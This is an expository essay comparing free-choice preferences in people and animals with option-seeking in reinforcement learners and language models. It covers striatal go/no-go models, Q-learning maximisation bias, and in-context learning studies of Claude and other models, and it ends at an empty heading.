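Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, describe a model that keeps two records for each action. It follows the anatomy of the striatum, where "go" neurons promote an action and "no-go" neurons hold it back. A burst of dopamine strengthens the go connections and weakens the no-go ones, while a dip does the reverse. In an experiment Collins and Frank cite, researchers used light to activate go neurons in mice just after the mice had acted, and the mice repeated the action. When the researchers activated no-go neurons, the mice avoided it.

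In the model, G is the go weight of an action, N is its no-go weight, and both start at 1. After each outcome they change as follows:

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

Here δ is the prediction error, which comes from a separate value estimate called the critic, and α is a learning rate. The model's tendency to take an action depends on G minus N.

Each change is proportional to the weight itself, so a large weight grows faster than a small one. Go weights therefore come to differ clearly among good options, and no-go weights among bad ones. Collins and Frank argue that a model with a single value per action can't produce this pattern. Such a model also can't account for some effects of dopamine drugs, which can change people's choices after they have finished learning.

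Cockburn and colleagues added their free-choice boost to a model of this kind by enlarging the updates that follow a positive error on a free trial. To see why the boost favours good options, consider a made-up example in which one option pays 80% of the time and another pays 20%. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, the effects of ordinary wins and losses roughly cancel, leaving the boost. On average it is the same size for both options, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. Suppose it raises every go weight by 20% and cuts every no-go weight by 20% in each round of trials, and that earlier learning left the two options with opposite weights.

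| | Good option, G − N | Poor option, G − N |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| After 1 round | 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |
| After 5 rounds | 4.98 − 0.16 = 4.8 | 1.24 − 0.66 = 0.6 |

After one round, both options have gained 0.5. After five rounds, the good one has gained 3.3 and the poor one 2.1, because a go weight can keep growing but a no-go weight can't fall below zero. The two learning rates gave the opposite order.

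It doesn't remove the premium for the poor option, though. What remains may be partly explained by people rarely picking poor options when they choose freely, which gives those options fewer boosted wins. If the poor option went through one round and the good one went through five, the poor option would gain 0.5 and the good one 3.3. There might also be a small premium for poor options that an experiment with 80 people couldn't detect.

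### The DARPP-32 gene

Cockburn and colleagues also tested the go and no-go account by comparing people with different variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. Earlier work had linked these variants to how much people learn from good outcomes compared with bad ones. In people with one variant, the premium was largest for the best characters, which won 80% of the time, and shrank as the chance of winning fell. In the other participants, it was largest for characters that won 60% of the time and smaller for better characters.

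The model reproduced both patterns when Cockburn and colleagues changed the balance between go and no-go learning. The boost adds most to the best options when go weights dominate, because those options already have large go weights. When no-go weights dominate, the boost matters more for mediocre options, since it can reduce their larger no-go weights.

The result links the premium to learning in the striatum, but Niv and colleagues note that it can't show how the boost works. The variants probably affect the balance between the two kinds of learning, not the free-choice boost. The sample of eighty people is small for a single-gene study, and many results of this kind in psychology have failed to replicate.

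### Other explanations of the boost

In the model, the boost is just a number that multiplies learning after a better-than-expected outcome on a free-choice trial. Niv and colleagues point out that larger dopamine signals are only one way the brain could produce this effect.

Attention is another possible explanation. People may look more closely at the characters and outcomes when they must earn points by choosing well than when they are following instructions. The brain would then represent the chosen character more strongly, and the same dopamine signal would cause more learning. Niv and colleagues find this plausible. But attention would probably help people learn from losses as well as wins, and the formula above gives no lasting premium when both learning rates rise together. Faster learning in both directions could produce a temporary premium for good characters, but it should also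 make poor free characters look worse for a while than equally poor forced ones, and people showed no such difference.

Random fluctuation in how valuable an option seems could also explain the bias. People tend to pick an option when it happens to seem good, so the chosen option's momentary value is above average on free trials but average on forced trials. If the extra activity that comes with this higher value strengthens learning, free choices get a boost without a special dopamine loop. But Niv and colleagues argue that this should produce the largest bias for options that started with a low value, and people showed a bias only for the good ones.

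In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 122 healthy adults as they either picked between two cards or confirmed a card the computer had picked. Part of the substantia nigra was more active when people saw the outcomes of their own choices, as the proposed loop would suggest. The loop should also amplify wins in particular, but choosing changed the difference in activity between wins and misses only in a region of the frontal cortex, where activity rose when people's own choices failed. In people who felt they had little control over their behaviour, prediction error signals in one part of the striatum were stronger when the computer picked than when they chose for themselves. Brain scans measure the midbrain only roughly, so these results are weak evidence against the loop, but they don't support it much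 either.

### Later experiments on free and forced choices

The behavioural side of the account has held up better. In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments in which people learned from both free and forced choices. They fitted learning models to people's decisions to estimate separate learning rates for good and bad news. People learned more from good news than from bad after free choices, but not after forced ones.

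The pattern was similar whether rewards were common or rare, and whether people chose by pressing a key or by holding back. The result for holding back is a mild difficulty for a mechanism that depends on releasing a brake on an action, since holding back involves no movement. But the striatum may help to select both kinds of decision, in which case the brake could be released either way. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary by Chambon's institute, ENS, suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they think they have.

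Three other pieces of evidence point the same way, with some complications:

- *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports that people learned faster from free choices than from instructed ones. One reason might be that a surprising reward after an instruction looks like a fluke, and so isn't very informative. As with attention, faster learning alone would not create a lasting premium. It has to be faster for gains than for losses.
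- *The influence of reward and loss outcomes* found that people repeated a task more often after choosing it than after being told to do it. In two of the experiments, rewards also swayed people's next choice more after tasks they had chosen. Stable preferences for one task explained some of the repetition but not all of it.
- *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences* discusses evidence that people and rhesus macaques learn more easily from someone else's mistake than from their own. Its explanation is that they had chosen the action behind their own mistake. This would amount to a low learning rate for losses after free choices. The argument works by ruling out other differences between watching and acting, so it is less direct than a comparison of free and forced trials.

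### From preferring what one chose to preferring to choose

Cockburn and colleagues measured how people valued characters that they had chosen in the past. Unlike Munuera and colleagues, they never asked people to pick between making a choice and having one imposed. A person could overrate every character they had ever chosen and still not care who makes the next choice. The account therefore needs another step to explain the free-choice premium, which is about the opportunity to choose.

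Temporal difference learning, in which an event gains value from what follows it, could supply that step. Suppose the better picture on a free screen and the only picture on a forced screen both give a reward 75% of the time. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 on free trials, the estimated value of the free picture settles at 0.9, while that of the forced picture stays at 0.75. If each screen takes on the value of its picture, with little discounting, the person will prefer the free screen unless the forced picture's reward rate rises to about 90%.

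Munuera and colleagues' participants were indifferent at 88%. Learning from gains about 2.4 times as fast as from losses would give that figure. The closeness of 88% and 90% is partly luck, because the rates of 0.3 and 0.1 are only illustrative, but the difference between the two rates doesn't need to be extreme to produce a premium of the size people show.

In Collins and Frank's model, the go and no-go weights guide the choice between actions, but a separate critic supplies the prediction errors and would normally pass value back to earlier events. The critic learns by the ordinary rule, without any boost for free choices, so the screen itself would inherit the inflated value only if the boost also reached the critic. Cockburn and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether it does.

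Alternatively, the model by Munuera and colleagues adds a fixed bonus to every freely obtained reward, and ordinary temporal difference learning passes that bonus back to the free option. The two accounts make different predictions when a picture always yields a reward (p = 1). The formula then gives V = 1 whatever the learning rates are, so unequal learning predicts indifference, while a bonus still predicts a preference for the free option. People still preferred the free choice in that case, and they didn't overrate the free pictures' odds, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on inflated estimates. Go weights could keep a boost from early wins, before the person came to expect them, but the boost would again have to get from the go weights to the screen.

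Romaniuk and colleagues tried to separate the moment when people learned that they would get to choose from the moment when they saw the result. The putamen, a part of the striatum, was more active when people saw that a choice was coming, before they had won anything, and 93% of them preferred the trials where they chose. This is consistent with the screen announcing a choice having gained value from what follows it. The computer copied people's own earlier picks to keep the rewards similar, but the typical participant still won only about 0.62 points on the computer's trials for each point on their own. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted the brain results for this difference, but the 93% figure may partly reflect a preference for trials where people won more points.

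### Whether learning produced the preference

If Cockburn and colleagues are right, the second condition holds, because learning produced the preference. The genome would supply a learning rule that responds more to better-than-expected outcomes after free choices, and the preference would develop as people made choices and were rewarded. The preference would not need to be innate, and the reward function would contain no reward for having options. Evolution may have kept the rule because it helps learners do well, but that would not show that it built in a preference for choice.

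There is good evidence that people learn more from gains than from losses after free choices, and fairly good evidence that this makes them overrate rewarding things they have chosen. Whether it also explains the preference for opportunities to choose is much less certain. People still prefer to choose when the outcome is certain, which the simple version of the rule can't explain. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that the premium on choosing was at least as large when people were trying to avoid losing money as when they were trying to win it, which is hard to reconcile with a bias that appears only for rewarding options. This objection isn't decisive, because avoiding a loss may feel like a win to someone who expected to lose.

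My best guess is that unequal learning explains part of the human premium and something closer to a bonus explains the rest.

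## Q-learning programs that overrate states with more actions

A learner can overrate its own choices even if it learns equally from gains and losses. Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses one learning rate for good and bad surprises and has no bonus for choosing. It can still rate a state with several actions above a state with only one, even when all the actions are equally good. The cause of this premium is fully understood, unlike the cause of the premium in people.

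### How Q-learning works

A state is a situation the program can be in, such as a position in a game. For each action a in each state s, Q-learning keeps a value estimate, Q(s, a). It predicts the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step the estimate changes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning is a form of temporal difference learning. It estimates the value of s′, the state the program has just reached, as max Q(s′, a′), the highest estimate among the actions available there.

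Suppose the program presses a button, gets no reward, and reaches a screen with two pictures whose estimates are 0.45 and 0.60. If γ is 1, the button's target is 0.60. If α is 0.5, the button's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

Using the highest estimate makes sense because the program can pick that action when it reaches the next state. The maximum would be exact if all the estimates were, but they come from limited experience, so some are too high and some too low.

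### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose both pictures are worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the other, so it averages 0.55. Taking the maximum favours overestimates, an effect called maximisation bias.

More realistically, the errors might be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is about the error left after averaging 25 tries of a picture that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average rating of a state whose actions are all truly worth 0.50.

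| Actions in the state | After 25 tries of each | After 100 tries | After 625 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The program learns a value of about 0.65 for a button that leads to the ten-picture screen and 0.50 for a button that leads to the forced screen. It therefore takes the first button, though it gains nothing by doing so. It would typically do the same even if the forced picture were worth 0.60, losing 0.1 of a reward each time.

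Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz first described the problem in 1993. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), Thrun and Schwartz showed that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. Ignoring γ, that is a third of ε for two actions and about four fifths of ε for ten. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in a similar simple setting, and that bound also grows with the noise and the number of actions.

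### How long the bias lasts

Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks in the right way, but this can take very long. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied the method to roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away, which was worth $0. Almost every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the figure was still almost $10, so a program that acted on either set of estimates would keep betting instead of walking away.

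The error grew so large because every bet leads back to the same table. An inflated maximum raises the targets for all the bets, which raises the next maximum. The discount, 0.95 in this experiment, limits the growth but doesn't stop it.

If the learning rate stays fixed, the estimates stay noisy however long training lasts. With α at 0.1 and a picture that gives a reward half the time, their standard deviation settles at about 0.11. The two-picture screen then keeps a premium of about 0.06, as long as the program goes on sampling both pictures. If the program mostly chooses the picture with the higher estimate, the premium is usually smaller, because it tests overrated estimates more often and corrects them.

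A textbook example by Sutton and Barto shows the more common case, in which the bias fades. A program can end an episode with no reward or move to a state with eight actions, each giving an average reward of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. After the program tries each action once, the best of the eight typically looks worth about 1.3. In a similar example in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020), Q-learning often took the worse branch early in training but later no longer seemed to favour it.

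### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's repair was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and train each on different experiences. To update A, the program finds the next action that A rates highest and then uses B's estimate of that action:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q_A in s′. Updates to B swap the roles of A and B. An action may rank highest in A because A overestimates it, but B's error for that action is independent, so B is as likely to underestimate it as to overestimate it. If every action is worth 0.5, the estimates for the two-picture and ten-picture screens both average 0.50, the same as for the forced screen, and the premium disappears.

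When the actions differ in value, the method can err in the other direction. Suppose one picture is worth 0.5 and the other 0.4, again with errors of 0.1. A picks the worse picture about 24% of the time, so the screen's average rating is about 0.48. A forced screen that shows only the better picture is worth 0.50, so the program now slightly favors the screen without a choice. The lower rating is fair in one sense, since a program that picks by estimates this noisy would take the worse picture about a quarter of the time. Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning also eventually reaches the correct values.

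### Value-based programs in 2025 and 2026

Modern versions replace the table of estimates with a neural network. In 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues found that the leading program of this kind, DQN, greatly overestimated values in some Atari video games. They proposed Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. The copy resembles the original, so the two make similar errors.

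Ten years later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates, as in van Hasselt's original method, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Giving each set its own network reduced it further, often causing underestimation, but improved scores less. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or harm depending on the situation. Developers who care about scores therefore have no strong reason to remove all of it.

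Another family of repairs uses pessimistic estimates. *Maxmin DQN*, reviewed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), trains several sets of estimates and uses the lowest one for each action before taking the maximum. This lowers the ratings of all states, including forced ones. With two sets and the same errors of 0.1, the forced screen's rating falls to about 0.44 and the two-picture screen's to about 0.49. The ratings are no longer inflated, but the two-picture screen keeps more than 80% of its premium over the forced one. A repair that fixes average overestimation may therefore do little to reduce a preference for states with more actions.

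The Atari results don't directly show a preference for states with more actions, because the program has the same set of actions throughout a game. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an overestimate that is equal everywhere leaves the program's preferences unchanged. The bias leads to option-seeking only if some states offer more actions than others, or if noise differs between them.

### Maximisation bias as an explanation of people

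In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) suggested that the same bias could produce the human free-choice premium. They simulated Q-learners choosing between a free choice and a fixed option with the same 50–50 outcomes, and the learners came to prefer the free choice.

They also varied how optimistic the learners were. Their rule replaces the maximum with the mixture of best and worst that Munuera and colleagues later used to model cautious people, in which β is the weight on the best. With two pictures worth 0.5, the lowest estimate is too low by as much as the highest is too high, so the free screen's average rating is

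0.5 + 0.056 × (2β − 1)

At β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0.5 the premium is zero, and below that the learner avoids choosing. Zorowitz and colleagues predicted that anxious people would show a weaker or reversed preference for choice, and left testing this to later research.

The account's second prediction is easier to check. The bias should fade when one option is clearly better, because a lucky error on a worse one then rarely matters. In a correction to their paper on what they call the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated this effect for three options. When the options are equally good, the estimate for the one that looks best is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. This overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

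The pictures in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues were much further apart than that. With payoff chances of 0.75 and 0.25 and about two dozen tries of each picture, the errors would be about 0.09 and the gap more than five times as large, so the predicted premium is less than a thousandth of a reward. When one picture always pays and the other never does, outcomes don't vary by chance, so the predicted premium is zero. Yet people preferred the free choice about as strongly in these blocks as when the pictures were equally good.

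The bias should also shrink as people see more outcomes, but in the block with equal pictures, where it should be largest, their preference grew. Noisy estimates may contribute when options are close, and they could explain why Suzuki's macaques responded to the number of good alternatives, but they can't be the main cause of the human premium.

### Training that takes no maximum

Q-learning is a value-based method. It learns how good each action is, and its policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use to post-train language models, adjust the policy itself. In their simplest form, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

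(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the score that followed the action, b is a baseline, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The model becomes more likely to repeat the action if the score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

The baseline can come from a value model, which predicts the average score that follows a state under the current policy. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) defines value this way, as an average with no maximum. If a state has ten actions worth 0.5 each, its average score is 0.5, the same as with one action. The policy may choose an action more often after a lucky score, but new answers get new scores, which on average reflect the action's true worth.

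There are practical reasons to avoid taking the maximum over action values. A language model picks each piece of text, or token, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that comparing that many action values at every position is intractable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that reliable value models are very hard to build, and does without them.

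*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two exceptions, methods that bring Q-learning to language models. Q-SFT uses the model's token probabilities to represent action values, and TBRM learns from a single temporal difference error for each response. Methods like these could introduce maximisation bias, depending on how they compute their targets.

Taking a maximum over action values also becomes practical when agents pick from a short list of actions. *RLiD* (2026) trains a model to select from a labelled menu instead of writing its action out as text. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it reached 99.3% success, while token-by-token training reached 86.6% and used more computation. RLiD still adjusts probabilities directly instead of taking a maximum. But a maximum over twenty actions would take little computation, and the menus would differ in length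 between states, which is when the bias matters.

Some methods combine the two approaches. In many robot-control programs, a policy learns to take whatever action a separate value network rates highest, so it learns to favor actions that the network overrates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes a common fix, which uses the lower of two value networks' estimates but can underestimate values. A value model used only as a baseline doesn't create this problem, because the policy learns from the scores its actions actually received.

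So current language models probably don't get a taste for options from maximisation bias.

### An error or a motive

A Q-learning program that picks the ten-picture screen does so because it overestimates the reward there, since its reward function gives nothing for having options. A program with a bonus for choosing could pick the same screen even if it estimated all the other rewards accurately.

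The two programs may look identical early in training, but they should come apart in several situations:

- **More experience.** The mistake usually shrinks as the estimates improve, while the bonus stays.
- **Useless additions.** Adding a clearly bad picture barely changes the maximum, so it doesn't attract a Q-learner. It could attract a program with a reward for the number of options.
- **Familiar states.** The mistake is largest where outcomes are noisy and the program has little data. A bonus applies equally in states the program knows well.
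- **Paying for options.** Both programs may give up reward to keep a choice. Better estimates would stop the first one from doing so, but not the second.

The bias also differs from deliberate exploration, in which a program favours actions it has rarely tried so that it can learn about them. Van Hasselt notes that Q-learning can overrate actions it has tried many times, as it did in roulette, so the extra visits may not teach it anything useful.

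By the first of the four conditions, maximisation bias doesn't count as an intrinsic preference, even though the program pursues options that bring it nothing. By the third, it matches the human case poorly. It explains little of the human premium, and ordinary Q-learning has neither the unequal learning rates nor the bonus that explain human option-seeking better. The bias is a separate reason to expect option-seeking in some AI systems, and evidence from brains adds no support for it.

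A program that stops learning at release keeps any overestimates that further training would have removed, so it could continue to give up reward to keep useless options open.

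## A language model and small networks given the same choice tasks

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release too, but it can still learn within a conversation. If a prompt lists the results of ten past bets and asks where to bet next, the model's answer depends on those results. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) calls such learning a central way language models adapt while in use. It adds that an AI agent's own actions partly determine the results it learns from next.

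Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested whether systems that learn in context learn more from good news than from bad news about their own choices, as people seem to. They gave one language model three tasks adapted from experiments on people, then trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task.

### Slot machines in a prompt

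The language model was Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. Each prompt told it to win as much as it could in casinos with two slot machines each, listed the results so far, and asked which of two machines to play next. After each answer, the experimenters' program drew a result at random, added it to the list and sent the updated prompt.

Schubert and colleagues then fitted a learning model to Claude's choices, searching for the values that best explained them. The model used the prediction-error rule with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, plus a number for how strictly the learner picks the machine with the higher estimate.

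In the first task, Claude saw only the outcomes of the machines it picked. It visited four casinos 24 times each, and every machine paid half a dollar either 25% or 75% of the time. Over 50 simulated runs, the learning rate averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. People who did the same task also learned more from good surprises, but the difference was smaller.

The second task also showed what the other machine would have given. Claude again learned more from good news than from bad news about the machine it had picked, but the reverse was true for the machine it hadn't. A simpler model, with one learning rate for outcomes that supported the choice and another for outcomes that counted against it, explained the choices better than a model with four rates. So Claude seemed to favour news that made its choice look right, whether the news was good or bad.

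In the third task, "someone else" played on some visits. The prompt reported which machine the other player used and how many points it gave, but those points didn't count towards Claude's total. Claude learned from its own plays at rates of 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. A single rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player.

This third result is the closest to the human finding about free and forced choices, but it has two weaknesses. Claude read about another player whose winnings it didn't share, instead of being forced to act itself, so the difference could come from who got the points and not from who chose. The evidence for equal learning is also only moderate. The model with a single learning rate for the other player's outcomes had an average probability of 0.77 when compared with the model with two, and the comparison penalises extra rates, so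 it could have missed a small asymmetry.

### How far these rates would inflate an estimate

The long-run formula from the account of the brain gives an option that wins with probability p an average estimate of pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where a and b are the learning rates for wins and losses. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves a general version, in which a learner with unequal rates settles on an expectile of its rewards, a kind of average that weights rewards above and below it differently.

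For a machine that wins half the time, the rates from Claude's first task give

V = (0.5 × 0.87) / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.435 / 0.485 ≈ 0.90

| True chance of a win | Estimate with rates 0.87 and 0.10 | Estimate with rates 0.35 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With the first pair of rates, a bad machine looks almost as good as a good one. The estimates for the 25% and 75% machines differ by only 0.22, while the true difference is 0.50.

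The inflation would also be larger than any that people seem to show. Learning about 2.4 times as fast from gains as from losses would explain how much Munuera and colleagues' participants gave up for a free choice. Claude learned 8.7 times as fast from gains as from losses in the first task and 4.4 times as fast in the third, so the ratio is not a fixed trait of the model.

The estimate also swings widely around its long-run average. With the first pair of rates, a single win raises an estimate of 0.50 to about 0.94, and six losses in a row then bring it back to 0.50.

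### Networks trained only on slot machines

In the second half of the study, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, without any text. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network through reward to be good at learning.

The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the network plays one set of slot machines while its parameters stay fixed. At each step it receives its last action and the resulting reward, so it can improve only by using this history, much as Claude used the list in its prompt. In the outer loop, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters after each episode to increase the total reward, then draws new machines with win chances anywhere from 0 to 100%. Because the best machine changes between episodes, the network can't memorise it and must learn how to find it.

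After 5,000 episodes, Schubert and colleagues stopped changing the parameters and gave the networks the three tasks. The networks earned more than Claude or people and showed the same three patterns. They learned more from better-than-expected outcomes for machines they had chosen, more from worse-than-expected outcomes for machines they hadn't chosen, and equally from both on forced trials. In the second task, their bias towards outcomes that supported their choice was even stronger than Claude's.

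These networks matter more than Claude for the inference from brains to AI systems. Claude may have picked up its pattern from text written by people who learn this way, but the networks learned only from reward and had no dopamine or anything like the brain circuit that Cockburn and colleagues proposed. If people and networks both favour good news about their own choices, the cause could be something general about learning to earn reward by choosing. Developers would then be likely to reproduce this preference when they train agents on similar problems. The outer loop used a policy-gradient method with a value model, which resembles how developers post-train many language models.

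The result for forced trials is weaker because the experimenters built a difference between free and forced trials into the design. A signal marked the forced trials for the networks, and the training algorithm excluded those trials when it adjusted the parameters, although the networks still received the outcomes and could use them later.

### Unbiased learners that look biased

A fitted learning rate describes behaviour, and different processes can produce the same behaviour. In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) simulated learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which treats good and bad news evenly, and fitted the usual model with separate, fixed learning rates to their choices. The fitted rates made these learners appear to favour good news about what they chose and bad news about what they didn't, although they had no such bias.

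This happens because a Bayesian learner changes its estimate less as evidence builds up. If it starts by treating every win chance as equally likely, its estimate for a machine is (wins + 1) / (tries + 2). After 15 wins in 20 tries, the estimate is 16/22, or about 0.73. One more loss lowers it to 16/23, or about 0.70. A learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.3 would drop from 0.73 to 0.51 after the same loss.

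If the other machine looks worth 0.60, the fixed-rate learner switches and the Bayesian learner stays. The fitted model's learning rate can't shrink over time, so the model fits the Bayesian learner's decision to stay most easily with a low learning rate for losses. The Bayesian learner then appears to ignore bad news about its own choices.

Schubert and colleagues trained their networks until, according to earlier research, such networks learn in a nearly Bayesian way. The networks' apparent bias may therefore be what a good, unbiased learner looks like under this kind of fit. Godara didn't simulate forced trials, but those could show equal learning from gains and losses for a similar reason. A player's tendency to stick with its own machine would lower the estimated learning rate for losses on its own choices, but not for losses on choices made by someone else.

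Schubert and colleagues instead suggest that the networks' unequal learning may be a rational strategy in these tasks and not a bias. Earlier simulations partly support this, because exaggerating the gap between two machines' payoffs can keep a learner from leaving the better one after a run of bad luck. On this explanation the networks' estimates are inflated, whereas on Godara's they may be accurate.

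Godara proposes a test to tell the two apart. After the task, the experimenter trains the learner separately on a new machine whose payoff lies between the two predictions, then offers a choice between the new machine and an old one. A learner with Claude's first pair of rates would value an old 50% machine at about 0.90, so it would prefer that machine to a new one that it had correctly learned pays 70% of the time. An unbiased learner would prefer the new machine. Schubert and colleagues didn't run this test.

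The criticism also applies to the human studies that rely on fitted rates, including the one by Chambon and colleagues. It applies much less to Cockburn and colleagues' experiment, where people preferred characters they had chosen over others with identical records, because that comparison doesn't depend on a fitted model. So there is better evidence that people overrate what they chose than that these networks do.

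### From a slot machine to a taste for choosing

Even if the inflated estimates are real, they last only for a single run, because the experiment did not change Claude's parameters and a new conversation starts without the list of results. The bias could still affect an agent that works on one task for a long time and keeps a record of its results, since it might stay too long with a tool or plan it picked. This preference for its past choices would last only as long as the record.

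Schubert and colleagues did not test whether Claude or the networks prefer having a choice, since both always had to play the casino they were given. A suitable test would offer two casinos with the same expected payoff, one where the model picks the machine and one where someone else does. If the inflated estimates affected the choice of casino, the model should prefer to pick for itself. With the rates from the first task, a machine someone else picked would have to win about 96% of the time to be as attractive as one the model picked that wins 75% of the time.

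To run the same test on the networks, the experimenters would need to make the payoffs of the two kinds of casino equal. The better of two machines with random win chances wins 67% of the time on average, while a machine picked at random wins 50%. If the payoffs differed in this way, a network trained on both kinds of casino would learn to prefer the one that offers a choice because it pays more.

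### Later tests on language models

No published study seems to have repeated the three tasks on language models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest experiments, the basic asymmetry held up in several other models from 2024, some newer models still stuck to their choices, and the asymmetry reversed in one kind of task.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five slot-machine tasks that showed the outcomes of every machine on offer. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.48 for outcomes that supported a choice and 0.17 for outcomes that counted against it. The first is about three times the second, an asymmetry in the same direction as Claude's. Godara's objection applies to this fit too. None of the tasks included another player, so they can't show whether the asymmetry depends on who chose.

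In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two options that each paid off 25% of the time. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after about 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model chose one side at least 80% of the time. Models that learn little from losses would behave this way, but so would models that repeat their earlier choices regardless of outcome. The analysis can't separate learning from gains and learning from losses, because it fitted a single learning rate, which came out between 0.09 and 0.33 depending on the condition.

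Other agents seem to switch options readily instead of sticking with one. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that in 78% to 91% of decisions, models made the same choice as a player who follows recent results, a much stronger recency bias than people have. Such a learner should drop an option soon after it gives a poor result.

The clearest reversal comes from a task with advice instead of rewards. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then showed it advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. GPT-4o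 and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

But Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. With its first answer hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supportive advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. With the answer visible, contrary advice still had twice the proper effect, after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer. Gemma therefore favoured its own choice but overweighted news against it. In Claude's fitted rates, both the choice bias and the weighting of news favoured its own choice.

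*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked newer models how strongly they expected to feel about winning or losing money. Eight of nine post-trained models rated their feelings about gains as stronger than their feelings about equal losses, while people in the same kind of task rated the two about equally. If models also give wins more weight when they learn, that could produce something like Claude's first result. But the models only rated expected feelings, and the task didn't require them to learn anything.

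The best evidence that the framing of a choice affects a newer model comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 4.2 standard deviations when it was told it could freely choose which to write, and by 3.2 when it was told which to write. The commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* argues that the result doesn't require anything like a self, because seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers. Lehr and colleagues dispute this and say that new data support them.

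GPT-4o may also be more sensitive to free choice here than people are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who chose to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than those told to write it. The model may be reproducing an effect that psychology textbooks present as better established than it is.

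## Reward functions produced by simulated evolution

Animals may value control because their ancestors were selected for it. If so, pigeons and people would not have to learn the preference, and AI systems would not inherit it. Catania and Sagvolden left open whether their pigeons' preference was learned or evolved, and this objection to extending the animal results to AI applies only if it evolved.

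### The case for an inborn need for control

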